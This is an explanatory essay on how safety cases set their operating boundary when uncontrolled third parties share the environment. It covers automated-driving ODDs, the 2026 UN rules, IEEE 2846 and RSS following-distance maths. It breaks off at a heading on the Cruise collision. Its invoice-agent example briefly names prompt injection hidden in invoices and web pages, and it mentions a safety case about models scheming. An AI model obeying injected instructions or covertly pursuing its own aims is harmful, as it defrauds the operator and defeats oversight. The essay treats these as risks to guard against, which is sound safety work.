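# Defining the operating boundary of a safety case when uncontrolled third parties share the environment

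## Safety cases, operating boundaries and third parties

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". The quoted words come from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* glossary entry, which contains the definition most writers repeat. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. Aerospace, car makers, healthcare and the managers of high-rise buildings have since adopted them too (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). The AI developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety policies.

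That condition is easy to meet on paper when the environment is a fenced factory floor, because the operator decides who enters and what they do there. But roads, email and the open internet contain people, companies and machines that the operator doesn't control, so a safety case for a system that works among them has to include assumptions about how they will behave. The case's operating boundary is the set of stated conditions within which its claims should hold.

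### The parts of a safety case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three main parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as a test result or an inspection report. The argument is the reasoning that connects the two, and engineers tend to neglect it. *Implementation of improved Air System Safety Case Regulation*, a 2019 notice from the British Military Aviation Authority, criticises large bodies of evidence presented without any explanation of how they support a safety claim.

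Goal Structuring Notation is a common way of drawing safety arguments as diagrams. A worked example in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British engineering body, shows how the parts fit together. The top claim is that an industrial press is acceptably safe to operate within a named plant. Smaller claims support it, one for each hazard. One is that the design deals sufficiently with the risk of the drive machinery trapping an operator's hands. That claim rests partly on another, that a safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and belts, for which the evidence is an inspection report. The diagram also records the top claim's context by citing documents that define "press", "operate" and the name of the plant.

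The last part is the assumption, which SCSC defines as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". Arguing hazard by hazard, for example, works only if the engineers have found every credible hazard. Whoever writes the case may record this as an assumption, and nothing then appears beneath it in the diagram.

### Claims the operator supports, assumptions the argument relies on

For a claim, the operator owes the reader reasons. For an assumption the operator owes only disclosure, although the conclusion depends on it just as heavily. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) makes the dependence visible by rewriting a claim G that carries an assumption A as the conditional claim G | A, "G given A". In ordinary probability the two relate as follows:

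P(G) = P(G | A) × P(A) + P(G | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the evidence supports a 99% chance that the system is safe when the assumption holds, and the assumption has a 90% chance of holding. If nobody knows how the system behaves when the assumption fails, the case supports an overall figure of only 0.99 × 0.90, or about 89%. Perfect test results under the assumption would raise that only to 90%. Raising it further requires either finding out more about the outside world or building a system that stays safe even if the assumption fails.

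Many assumptions are reasonable. Guidance in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* lets an engineer argue that one system is safe given that a neighbouring system is in a certain configuration. Similarly, *Agentao* (2026) describes a program that enforces rules on what an AI agent may do to the computer it runs on. The program's designers assume that the operating system and file permissions work as documented, and they list a fully compromised host machine among the things the program does not defend against. A customer can read these assumptions and decide whether the host machine can be trusted.

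Problems arise when a safety case presents an assumption as something else. Graydon (2014), in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context*, discusses a diagram in which the statement "System has no common mode failures" (no single cause knocks out several components at once) is attached to a failure-rate claim as if it were background information. The statement is a premise, and if it is false, the failure rate is wrong. A phrase such as "for use with approved suppliers" can cause the same problem. It reads like a description of the product's purpose, but the argument may depend on the much stronger assumption that only approved suppliers can get a message to the system.

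### Why every case needs a boundary

The Military Aviation Authority says a safety argument is "impossible to make without considering the specific context of use", and wants that context settled before anyone drafts the argument. The hazards depend on where the system works and who is nearby, so an engineer who does not know the setting cannot list them. For the same reason, the authority expects a review of the case whenever an aircraft takes on a new kind of operation or enters a new environment.

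*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) asks for a statement of what is inside the assured system, what is part of its environment, what is out of scope, and how the system may change while the claim is in force. The paper applies this to a fictional robot maker that wants an AI agent to write product code. The assurance covers the agent as the company has configured it, including its permissions and the monitoring of its code. The company relies on the internet, the law and the underlying AI model as supplied, but does not assure them. The claim lasts three months, and a new version of the model may not merge code until the company has validated it again.

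Readers can interpret a vague operating boundary differently. Graydon warns that confidence in the safety claim may then be misplaced, since the engineer who wrote the case and the manager who signed it can agree on the words while picturing different conditions. Precise wording does not always solve this problem when the system contains machine learning. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid (2024) point out that a simple sensor can detect when a machine has left its permitted temperature range, whereas a learned model divides up the world in ways its designers never wrote down. One image recogniser mistook street art for a bus. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an automated test car repeatedly changed its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle before hitting and killing her. Ryan and McDermid want engineers to work out the model's actual boundary from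 the model itself, though they say they do not know how feasible that is.

A boundary that is too wide includes conditions for which the operator has no evidence. The remedy in the SCSC standard is to restate the claim, perhaps by bounding it more carefully, then check each higher claim that depended on it and reword any that no longer hold as written. This is honest, but hard to accept when the change reaches the top claim, which is usually the one someone wanted to use to sell the system.

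A safety claim with too narrow a boundary may be true but of little use. Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that its models could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing their own aims) when deployed inside Google. Barrett and colleagues tried to build this case into the one for their robot maker but found it of limited use. DeepMind had assumed Google's internal oversight, which a customer who buys the model does not get. The threshold for "severe" harm, which reviewers had read as more than a billion dollars, was also far too high for an ordinary business.

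A related mistake is to define the system itself too narrowly. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, observe that engineers often count only the mechanism and its immediate users as "the system" and overlook the wider social setting. They link this habit to accidents in which components that each worked correctly combined badly, with examples ranging from Chernobyl to the miscarriages of justice that followed from the British Post Office's Horizon accounting software. They add that assumptions about the environment are often the most fault-prone part of the engineering effort.

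AI developers are also tempted to write the safety case last. Feakins and colleagues criticise the current practice of justifying an AI system after development, largely by pointing to tests that found no problems. The Military Aviation Authority calls a case written this late an "apologetic Safety Case", which offers the best argument that the available evidence allows. Developers who draw the boundary at that stage will tend to fit it to the evidence they already have, and it may leave out the places where third parties encounter the system.

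### Who counts as a third party

A third party is any person, organisation or software agent that can affect the system or be affected by it, and that neither the developer nor the operator controls. The operator's employees are therefore not third parties, even if they are careless.

Regulators of physical machines have mostly thought about the people a machine might hurt. For drones, the UK Civil Aviation Authority equates third parties with "uninvolved persons". The CAA's *GM1 Article 2(18) Definitions* includes in this group anyone who takes no part in the flight, and anyone who has not received clear instructions and safety precautions, including what to do if the drone misbehaves. This test is useful because it depends on what the operator has told people, not on where they stand. But it leaves out the person on the ground with a radio jammer, who matters because of what they can do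 to the drone. Bloomfield and Rushby note a corresponding division in engineering, where security concerns the effect of the environment on the system, and dependability, which includes safety, concerns the effect of the system on the environment.

We can sort third parties by whether they act on the system or are exposed to it, and by their conduct. Cooperative parties follow the rules and mean the system no harm. Careless parties make mistakes or break rules without aiming to defeat the system. Adversaries choose their actions to make the system fail or misbehave.

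| | Acts on the system | Exposed to the system |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Driving: a police officer waves an automated car through a junction. Software: a supplier sends a correct invoice in the agreed format. | Driving: a pedestrian waits at the kerb for the signal. Software: a customer has an accurate record in a database that an agent edits. |
| Careless | Driving: a motorist cuts in without signalling. Software: a shop leaves last year's prices on a web page that an agent reads. | Driving: a cyclist rides at night without lights. Software: a firm leaves a server open to the internet, where a wandering agent can alter its files. |
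| Adversarial | Driving: a vandal alters a road sign to mislead the car's cameras. Software: an attacker hides instructions to an agent in a web page. | Driving: a fraudster steps in front of the car to stage a collision and claim damages. Software: a customer baits a refund agent into a false accusation, then demands compensation. |

The columns describe roles, and one person can fill both, as when the motorist who cuts in is also the one the car hits. The rows are harder to apply than they look, because the system often cannot distinguish one kind of conduct from another. A wrong account number on an invoice looks the same whether a tired clerk or a thief typed it. An operator who writes "we assume suppliers are cooperative" may have no way of noticing when that stops being true.

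### LLM agents and the invoice example

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text in response. An LLM agent is such a model connected to tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a payment system. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, describes it as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model picks an action, a program carries it out, and the result comes back as more text, which the model uses to choose its next action. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) stresses that this loop is closed, because the agent's plans change the world it later observes. An agent that misreads a document may act on the mistake several times before anybody looks, whereas a chatbot would only give a bad answer.

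Agents also routinely deal with outsiders. The Gradient Institute's *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), which the Australian government commissioned, predicts that company agents will increasingly deal with the agents of suppliers, customers and unknown counterparties. A counterparty is a third party that an agent deals with directly.

A company might use an LLM agent to handle invoices. The agent reads emails from suppliers, checks on the web that each supplier exists and that its details match, and schedules payments through the company's bank. If something does not match, it writes to the supplier and reads the reply. The agent's third parties include the following.

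- Honest suppliers can send the same invoice twice or mistype an account number. They can suffer late payment, or lose a contract because the agent wrongly flagged them as fraudulent.
- A supplier's own invoicing agent can flood the inbox with reminders, or accept a change of terms that neither company wanted. It can also act on a mistaken confirmation and ship goods that nobody ordered.
- Fraudsters can pose as a supplier and announce new bank details, or plant text in an invoice that the agent treats as an instruction (prompt injection). They have little to lose from the agent, but an innocent firm whose name they borrow has a good deal.
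- Owners of websites and business registers can publish stale or false entries. The agent can burden their servers with requests, or submit a form and change a record it was only supposed to read.
- The bank can delay or reject a payment, and can find itself untangling hundreds of wrong ones.
- The vendor of the underlying model, if the company buys it in, can change the model without notice, which Lee and colleagues count among the reasons why older safety-case methods fit AI badly. The vendor in turn may take the blame for a failure that the company's own configuration caused.
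- Bystanders do nothing to the agent at all. A contractor's home address may sit in an attachment that the agent forwards to the wrong firm.

Now suppose the company writes a safety case. It might claim that the agent cannot pay into any account that the finance team has not confirmed by telephone, and offer as evidence the code of a payment system that rejects every other account. The system rejects those accounts whatever a supplier or a fraudster writes in an email. The company might also assume that the bank pays the account named in the order, which a contract and a long record support. And it might assume that a message from a supplier's usual address comes from that supplier. That would make the rest of the argument much shorter, but one stolen password would make the assumption false. Both assumptions are about outsiders, and they would look the same in a diagram. What may a safety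 case assume about outsiders, and what must it withstand from them?

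## The operational design domain in automated driving

Companies that build automated cars met this problem early, because their cars share the road with strangers from the first test drive. They call the main part of their operating boundary the operational design domain, or ODD. The usual definition comes from J3016, a vocabulary standard from the engineering body SAE International. As Ryan and McDermid quote it, the ODD consists of the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". These include, but are not limited to, environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and "the requisite presence or absence of certain traffic or roadway characteristics".

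The ODD belongs to a feature, so the same car can have one ODD for freeway driving and a much narrower one for parking itself. The phrase "designed to function" describes an intention. Engineers can design a car for rain without evidence that it is safe in rain, so the safety case has to supply that evidence.

The ODD is different from the conditions a car is actually in, though people easily confuse them. If a taxi's ODD excludes snow and it starts snowing, the ODD stays the same and the car is now outside it. Monitoring consists of comparing the ODD with the current conditions, so it helps to have separate terms for them.

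The intended use, a separate concept, is what the operator wants the service for, such as carrying passengers around a city at any hour. Passengers also want to travel when it snows, perhaps more than usual, so a company will feel some pressure to widen the ODD before it has the evidence to justify it.

The concept of operations describes how the company runs the service, including where the cars charge, who answers police calls, and what remote staff do. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises a British paper that separates four kinds of remote work: disabling a car's automated driving, monitoring the fleet, advising a car that keeps driving itself, and driving a car remotely. The paper also suggests possible new rules for what a car should do when expected help does not arrive. A taxi that needs remote advice at a blocked junction also needs a phone signal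 there, so a staffing decision can add a condition to the ODD.

### An ODD for a driverless taxi

A fictional taxi company might write its ODD as follows.

| Element | Inside the ODD | Outside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Mapped public roads within the city limits | Private car parks, unpaved roads |
| Roads | Streets and freeways with limits up to 65 mph | Roads with higher limits |
| Weather | Rain up to 8 mm an hour, visibility of at least 150 metres | Snow, ice, standing water |
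| Light | Day and night | Low sun straight ahead at over 45 mph |
| Other road users | Cars, lorries, motorcycles, cyclists, pedestrians, animals, emergency vehicles | None |
| Connection | A signal good enough for remote advice | Tunnels without a signal |
| Road works | Marked lane closures on streets with limits up to 35 mph | All closures on freeways |

The company's control over the conditions in these rows varies widely. It chooses the area and the roads when it plans a route. It can't choose the weather, but it can keep the cars in the depot when the forecast is bad. The row on other road users only describes who is there, because the company can't control whether cyclists and others use the road. The last row depends on when a road crew sets out cones.

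### What the ODD does in the safety argument

The ODD first limits the claim. Hawkins, in *Defining the operating environment*, traces the limits to what the car can perceive and physically do. For example, cameras may work poorly in low sun, and stopping distances grow on ice. But Hawkins says that the vehicle must be safe under all conditions, and the ODD limits only where it may drive itself. So if the car crashed in snow that was outside its ODD, the taxi company would still have to explain why the car was driving itself.

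Engineers next use the ODD to generate test scenarios. They pick ranges from it, such as rain after dark, and then fix exact values for each test. The table above does not show how often each condition occurs, and these frequencies can change the test results a good deal. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will measure 94% accuracy, and one who reverses the numbers will measure 86%. With cats and dogs in the proportions found in Germany, the figure is 90.7%. Wiesbrock therefore assigns probabilities to the conditions in an ODD, using automatic trains as the worked example, so that tests reflect what the system will meet in service.

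Representative tests can hide failures in rare but dangerous conditions. If an automated taxi meets a closure on one freeway trip in 10,000 and mishandles every closure, it can still complete 99.99% of its freeway trips correctly. To notice the problem, the company needs a separate set of closure tests with its own pass mark.

The ODD also determines what the car must monitor, since the car needs a way to tell whether each condition still holds. A rain sensor and a map cover two rows of the table fairly well. Recognising a closure is harder, because before it drives in, the car has to interpret cones, signs, parked trucks and sometimes a person waving.

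When the car detects that it has left the ODD, or is about to, it must fall back to a safe state. It can hand control to a human driver if there is one. A driverless taxi has to reach a safe state by itself, usually by stopping, and the best place to stop depends on who else is on the road.

### The 2026 UN regulations

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). It comes in two versions, because countries admit cars to the market in different ways. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries whose authorities approve a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

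Neither version has much legal force yet. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave governments six months to object to Regulation No. 185, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. It will fail if more than a fifth of the contracting parties object. The global regulation works only through national rules, and according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own.

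The UN's working party approved the draft rules in January 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), the last edits before the vote mostly tidied the numbering but also changed the requirements on fallback and data recording. According to Sidley, the draft requires a manufacturer to describe the ODD's geographic limits, road types, road conditions, speed limits, weather and lighting. The description must also cover other road users and the traffic context. The draft includes rules of conduct, such as that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but no numerical performance targets.

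The assessment relies mainly on the safety case, in which the manufacturer must set out claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk within its ODD. Authorities may then run their own tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a European Commission note on how they should choose the scenarios, which depend on the driving feature, its ODD and the scenarios in the safety case. If the manufacturer overlooks a condition, the authorities may therefore overlook it too, unless they think of it independently.

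The rules on leaving the ODD have more to do with third parties. The car must be able to reach a "mitigated risk condition", which usually means a stop. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) summarises guidance that SAE proposed in April 2026. Under this proposal, every car that leaves its ODD must aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules, whether or not a person is available to take over. Canada has suggested listing a stop in the lane, on the shoulder or in a parking spot as examples. These places are very different for the driver behind. GlobalAutoRegs notes that the drafting group postponed the question of a car that chooses a bad place to stop and contributes to a collision there.

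After deployment, manufacturers must notify authorities promptly of critical occurrences, report other significant events within a short time, and send periodic reports on trends. An onboard recorder must log each exit from the ODD and each fallback, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The consumer group Consumer Reports (2026) wants American crash reports to include whether the car was outside its ODD, along with the miles driven, since a count of crashes means little without them. This seems right, because an operator that never learns how often its cars leave the ODD can't tell whether the boundary works.

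Industry and consumer groups disagree about who should check the safety case. Consumer Reports fears that without independent assessment it will become a documentation exercise. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a trade body, argues that manufacturers already have a strong reason to define the ODD precisely, because a loose definition gives them more to validate. That argument is strongest where an outsider decides how much validation is enough, because a manufacturer that certifies its own cars can write a broad ODD and test it thinly. The Alliance also asks for a way to make small changes to an ODD without recertifying the whole system. This request is more convincing, because an operator who wants to avoid the paperwork may delay a restriction that would make the cars safer.

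### Conditions that matter to a learned model

An ODD like the taxi company's is based on the assumption that terms such as "heavy rain" describe the conditions that affect how well the car drives. Ryan and McDermid's point that a learned model has its own boundaries is a reason to doubt this. People include fog and rain in the ODD because human drivers find them difficult, but a network might handle both and still fail on a painted wall.

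Ryan and McDermid worry that when engineers use the same human description to choose the training data, design the tests and plan the monitoring, all three can miss the same thing. They write that refining the description or collecting more data would at best "plug a few more holes" and may create false confidence. Once engineers have probed the model and found the gaps, Ryan and McDermid recommend looking for protection elsewhere in the system before retraining the model, because each retraining can move the boundary again.

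The objection is strong against anyone who treats a detailed ODD as proof of safety, but it does not show that companies should stop writing ODDs in human terms. Dispatchers, passengers and city officials can act on "no snow", whereas nobody could plan a day's taxi service around a region in a space of pixel values. Ryan and McDermid themselves keep the human description as a starting point, and the best reply to the objection is to keep it and use data to correct it.

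Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, offer one way of doing this. They point out that the ranges in an ODD are often easy to state, while the relations between them can be almost impossible to write down in advance. A car may be safe at 65 mph and safe in heavy rain, for example, but not at 65 mph in heavy rain. Their method treats each recorded operating condition as a point whose coordinates are measurements, such as speed and rainfall. Around every point i it places a bell-shaped function αᵢ, which equals 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. A new condition x then gets an overall score:

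α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If two recorded points lie near x and contribute 0.5 and 0.4, and the rest are too far away to matter, the score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The condition is inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. Engineers decide what share of genuine operating conditions they are willing to exclude by mistake, then use recordings they held back to set the threshold. They can also supply points known to lie outside the ODD. If any of these points scores too high, the method repeatedly narrows whichever bell contributes most to the score, until every outside point scores below a stricter limit.

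Christensen and colleagues tested the method on synthetic benchmarks and an aviation case, so its value on a crowded road is unproven. It addresses the problem of combinations and avoids drawing a simple outline around the data that would include untested gaps. But it answers only part of Ryan and McDermid's objection. The method maps where the recordings lie, which may not be where the model performs well, and people still choose what to measure. If the recordings contain speed, rain and light but nothing about road works, a closed freeway on a dry afternoon would get the same score as an open one.

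### Waymo and the closed freeway

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless taxis from the state's freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. Fortune reported that month that the company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its cars continued to operate on city streets.

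If Waymo's ODD excluded freeway closures, as the fictional taxi's does, the cars left their ODD when they drove into one, and the fault lies in the monitoring or the fallback. If the ODD included closures, the fault lies in the driving, and the incidents are evidence against the claim that the cars can handle closures. An investigator can use this distinction to identify which part of the safety case to repair, though the danger to a road worker in the closure is the same in both cases.

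Waymo's general record doesn't settle the matter either. Fortune reported that the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. That is a large benefit, but the average gives very little weight to events as rare as a closed freeway.

There is a practical case for excluding temporary conditions that other people create, such as road closures, from the ODD. Road crews improvise, and no manufacturer can test every arrangement of cones, flares and hand signals. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that the UN draft makes manufacturers address "reasonably foreseeable" situations without indicating how many are enough, which it thinks creates "an infinite test space". An operator that excludes closures makes a narrower safety claim, which it may have enough evidence to support.

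Yet an exclusion protects people only if the car learns of the condition in time. Snow is usually forecast, but a crew can close a road in the time between one taxi and the next. Closures are also common enough to be expected. The UN's regulation on driver assistance, in the text on EUR-Lex, describes an automated driving system as one that can manage every situation "reasonably expected" within its ODD without further help from the driver. Road works can reasonably be expected on a freeway, and so can the police. Hawkins cites a list by the safety researchers Koopman and Fratrik that includes police traffic stops as an example of something rare but in scope.

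The sensible course is to separate meeting a closure from driving through one. An operator can exclude driving through closures, and probably should until it has good evidence that the car can do so safely. But an ODD that includes freeways has to include meeting a closure, because nobody can guarantee that the taxi won't meet one. The operator would claim that the car recognises the closure in time, stays out, and then follows the diversion or stops where it endangers nobody. By this standard, the last row of the fictional ODD is a mistake. Removing freeways from the ODD, as California's ban does for now, eliminates the high speeds but not the closures, because crews and police also close city streets.

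The patrol cars are harder to fit into an ODD, which can list police vehicles among the things a taxi may meet but does not cover what they do, such as holding back traffic. In April 2026 the British research group WMG proposed correcting the UN guidance on safety cases on this point because, as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) records, the ODD does not define traffic behaviour. The safety case must cover behaviour separately, through its assumptions about other road users and its tests of how the car responds to them. The UN group's programme for its next phase includes emergency vehicles and people with authority to direct traffic. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is taking comments until July 2027 on voluntary guidance that may have chapters on work zones and emergency responders.

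Operators could make up-to-date information about closures a condition of the ODD. Koopman and Fratrik's list already includes the "availability and freshness" of infrastructure data. A taxi company might keep its cars off the freeway whenever its feed of planned closures is more than fifteen minutes old. This would help with scheduled road works, but it depends on a crew that does not work for the taxi company entering the closure in the system before putting out the cones.

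## Assumptions about how other road users behave

An ODD lists pedestrians but doesn't cover what they might do, so an engineer can't use it to decide how fast the fictional taxi may drive past one on the kerb. Assuming the pedestrian might dash out at any moment would force the taxi to crawl, while assuming they will certainly stay put would let it pass at the speed limit, so the engineer has to assume something in between.

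Even the most cautious driving depends on assumptions about how other road users will behave. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, describe a car on a busy highway with other cars on every side. Its driver cannot guarantee that none of them will swerve into it, and a rule against getting into that position would amount to "staying in the parking lot". Human drivers accept the risk because they know from experience roughly what other people do. The engineering association IEEE (2023) argues that automated cars will have to make similar assumptions.

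### Bounds on foreseeable behaviour

IEEE 2846-2022, *Standard for Assumptions in Safety-Related Models for Automated Driving Systems*, published in April 2022, gives a minimum set of "reasonably foreseeable" behaviours that developers have to consider. The working group's overview (IEEE, 2022) defines "reasonably foreseeable" as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". This definition excludes physically impossible behaviour and behaviour that is possible but almost never happens.

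The working group began with common driving situations. For each kind of road user in each situation, it identified the movements that could endanger the automated car and required a limit on each. The overview gives examples.

| Situation | What the developer has to bound |
|---|---|
| Following another road user | How hard they may brake |
| Driving alongside one | Their sideways speed and acceleration, and their response time |
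| Driving with one behind | How fast they may accelerate, how weakly they may brake, and how slowly they may respond |
| A person crossing the road | Their speed, how quickly they may change direction, and their response time |

Foreseeable behaviour includes unlawful behaviour. The crossing scenario covers people who walk against the signal, and the junction scenarios cover drivers who ignore a red light.

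The overview gives the bounds, such as a maximum braking rate, as symbols without numerical values. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, helps developers choose the values. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (2025) covers how to find values that suit the situation, update them as the situation changes, and check them against the behaviour of the resulting model. An amendment to the main standard, 2846a-2025, adds situations and kinds of road user. Although its number contains the year 2025, the amendment was published in May 2026, according to IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026).

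A car can conform to the standard and still be dangerous. IEEE excludes errors of perception and prediction from the standard's scope, so the bounds on a cyclist's behaviour don't help if the car mistakes the cyclist for a signpost. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) adds that the standard neither gives a procedure for assessing conformity nor prescribes how the automated car itself should behave. The standard also doesn't guarantee that two conforming cars will be safe around each other. Its main value is that it makes developers write down assumptions they might otherwise leave implicit in code, where no reviewer would question them.

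Finding good figures for road users' behavior is hard, as one early attempt shows. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) used almost three hours of drone recordings from a university campus in Aachen, covering 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. It took the highest value observed in each situation as the bound. The recordings contained 4,416 cases of a car driving alongside a pedestrian but only 73 of a car alongside a cyclist, and the highest sideways speed listed for cyclists is zero.

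A developer who copied that figure would assume that cyclists never drift towards a car. Yet if one cyclist in 25 did so, a sample of 73 would still have about a 5% chance of including none who did. The maximum also depends on the length of the recording, since another hour can raise it but never lower it.

### How far behind to drive

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the best-known formal use of such bounds, is older than the IEEE standard. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, as a mathematical interpretation of the legal duty to take reasonable care. The simplest of its five rules is not to hit someone from behind. To obey it, a car needs to leave a gap large enough for the worst case that its designers consider reasonable.

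In that case, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the designers assume it can. The rear car takes some time to respond and may even be accelerating in the meantime. It then brakes at the lowest rate its designers can guarantee. The quantities are:

- v and w, the speeds of the rear and front cars
- ρ, the rear car's response time
- a, its greatest acceleration during that time
- b, its guaranteed braking
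- B, the front car's assumed maximum braking

During the response time, the rear car covers vρ + aρ²/2 and reaches a speed of v + ρa. A car that brakes steadily needs a distance equal to its speed squared divided by twice its braking rate, so the rear car travels another (v + ρa)²/(2b) before it stops. The front car travels w²/(2B). The gap has to cover the difference:

d = max(0, vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + ρa)²/(2b) − w²/(2B))

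The maximum is there because the difference can be negative when the front car is much faster, and a gap can't be less than zero.

Comparing where the two cars stop is enough. Under the RSS assumption that b is smaller than B, the front car slows faster from the moment the cars are at equal speed, and the gap shrinks until both stop. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

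Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, about 45 mph. The rear car responds in 0.5 seconds, may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at no less than 4 m/s². Its designers assume that the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 metres while responding and 55.125 metres while braking from 21 m/s. The front car covers 25 metres while braking. The safe gap is 10.25 + 55.125 − 25, or about 40.4 metres.

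If the front car stops dead, perhaps because it hits a stationary lorry, it no longer travels 25 metres while braking, so the safe gap increases to about 65.4 metres. A rear car that had left 40.4 metres would hit the front car at about 14 m/s, or 32 mph, even though it had done everything the formula required.

A smaller error also matters. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 20 metres, and the rear car hits it at about 6 m/s. Two cars that conform to IEEE 2846 could collide this way if one company assumes that nobody brakes harder than 8 m/s² and another builds cars that brake at 10 in an emergency.

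The rear car's manufacturer can measure and improve the car's response time and brakes. Raising its guaranteed braking from 4 to 6 m/s², for example, would cut the safe gap from 40.4 metres to 22. But the calculation would still subtract 25 metres for the front car's braking distance, which depends on that car's tyres and brakes and on how hard its driver presses the pedal. The rear car can measure the front car's speed, but it cannot determine how hard the front car can brake.

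*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that cars following the RSS rules do not collide front to back. The proof assumes that the front car brakes at a rate no greater than B, and this assumption still needs evidence about traffic.

Designers could avoid the problem by always assuming that the front car might stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this because it doesn't allow traffic to flow normally. If every car is five metres long and travels at 20 m/s, increasing the gaps from 40.4 to 65.4 metres reduces the flow in a lane from about 1,590 cars an hour to about 1,020. Other drivers would also keep cutting into the longer gaps. Some trade-off between safety and traffic flow is unavoidable, so someone has to decide which assumptions about other drivers are acceptable.

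### Who decides what is foreseeable

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the figures, since these determine what every driver, human or robotic, may expect of others. According to IEEE's overview, Germany has done this for braking by allowing an automated car to assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². In the worked example, that assumption would lengthen the gap to 45.4 metres. The only other regulatory precedent IEEE found at the time was a UN rule on automated lane-keeping that classes braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre.

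For most other behaviour the industry writes its own assumptions. The eight voting members of the IEEE group are Aurora, Denso, Foretellix, Nvidia, Qualcomm, Uber, Waymo and Zoox, and IEEE notes that regulators attend occasionally as observers. These companies probably know more about traffic than anyone else. They also benefit from generous assumptions, which allow taxis to drive faster, while pedestrians, who bear much of the risk, have no vote. Regulators would do well to ask for the data behind each figure, even where they let the manufacturer choose it.

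Connected Automated Driving reports that the UN regulations require a system to perform at least at the level of a "competent and careful human driver". This more general standard helps us decide which behaviour is foreseeable, because we can ask what such a driver would expect. A careful driver who sees a ball roll into the road expects a child to follow it, even though usually none does.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) instead treats a risk as unreasonable if it is higher overall than with a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service. Manually driven vehicles include those with tired and drunk drivers, so this test seems easier to pass than comparison with a careful driver. However, it is based on overall harm, whereas the careful-driver test depends on how a hypothetical person would drive, which experts can disagree about. GlobalAutoRegs'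 *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises a British proposal that manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the careful-driver standard, whether by comparing the system with a reference driver or by assessing its behaviour in some other way. This would at least let an assessor check whether a manufacturer had assumed a driver who was unusually slow to react.

The behaviour of children and animals is harder to predict because they may not know the rules. A proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would count them as "other road users" in the UN guidance. The safety case would have to cover them and allow for their lower predictability wherever they are relevant to the ODD. A companion proposal, also on GlobalAutoRegs, would add them to the examples of objects that matter for safety, including when they are underneath the vehicle.

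The UN experts had discussed a related amendment in May 2026 from Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with how AI affects animals. According to GlobalAutoRegs, some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the group put off the question until July. The definition does need a limit, but that is no reason to leave out dogs or deer, and the draft regulation already described how animals may behave. In practice, the bounds on assumed behaviour should be wider for children. A taxi might reasonably assume that an adult waiting at the kerb will stay there for the next second, but not that a six-year-old will.

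### The Cruise collision

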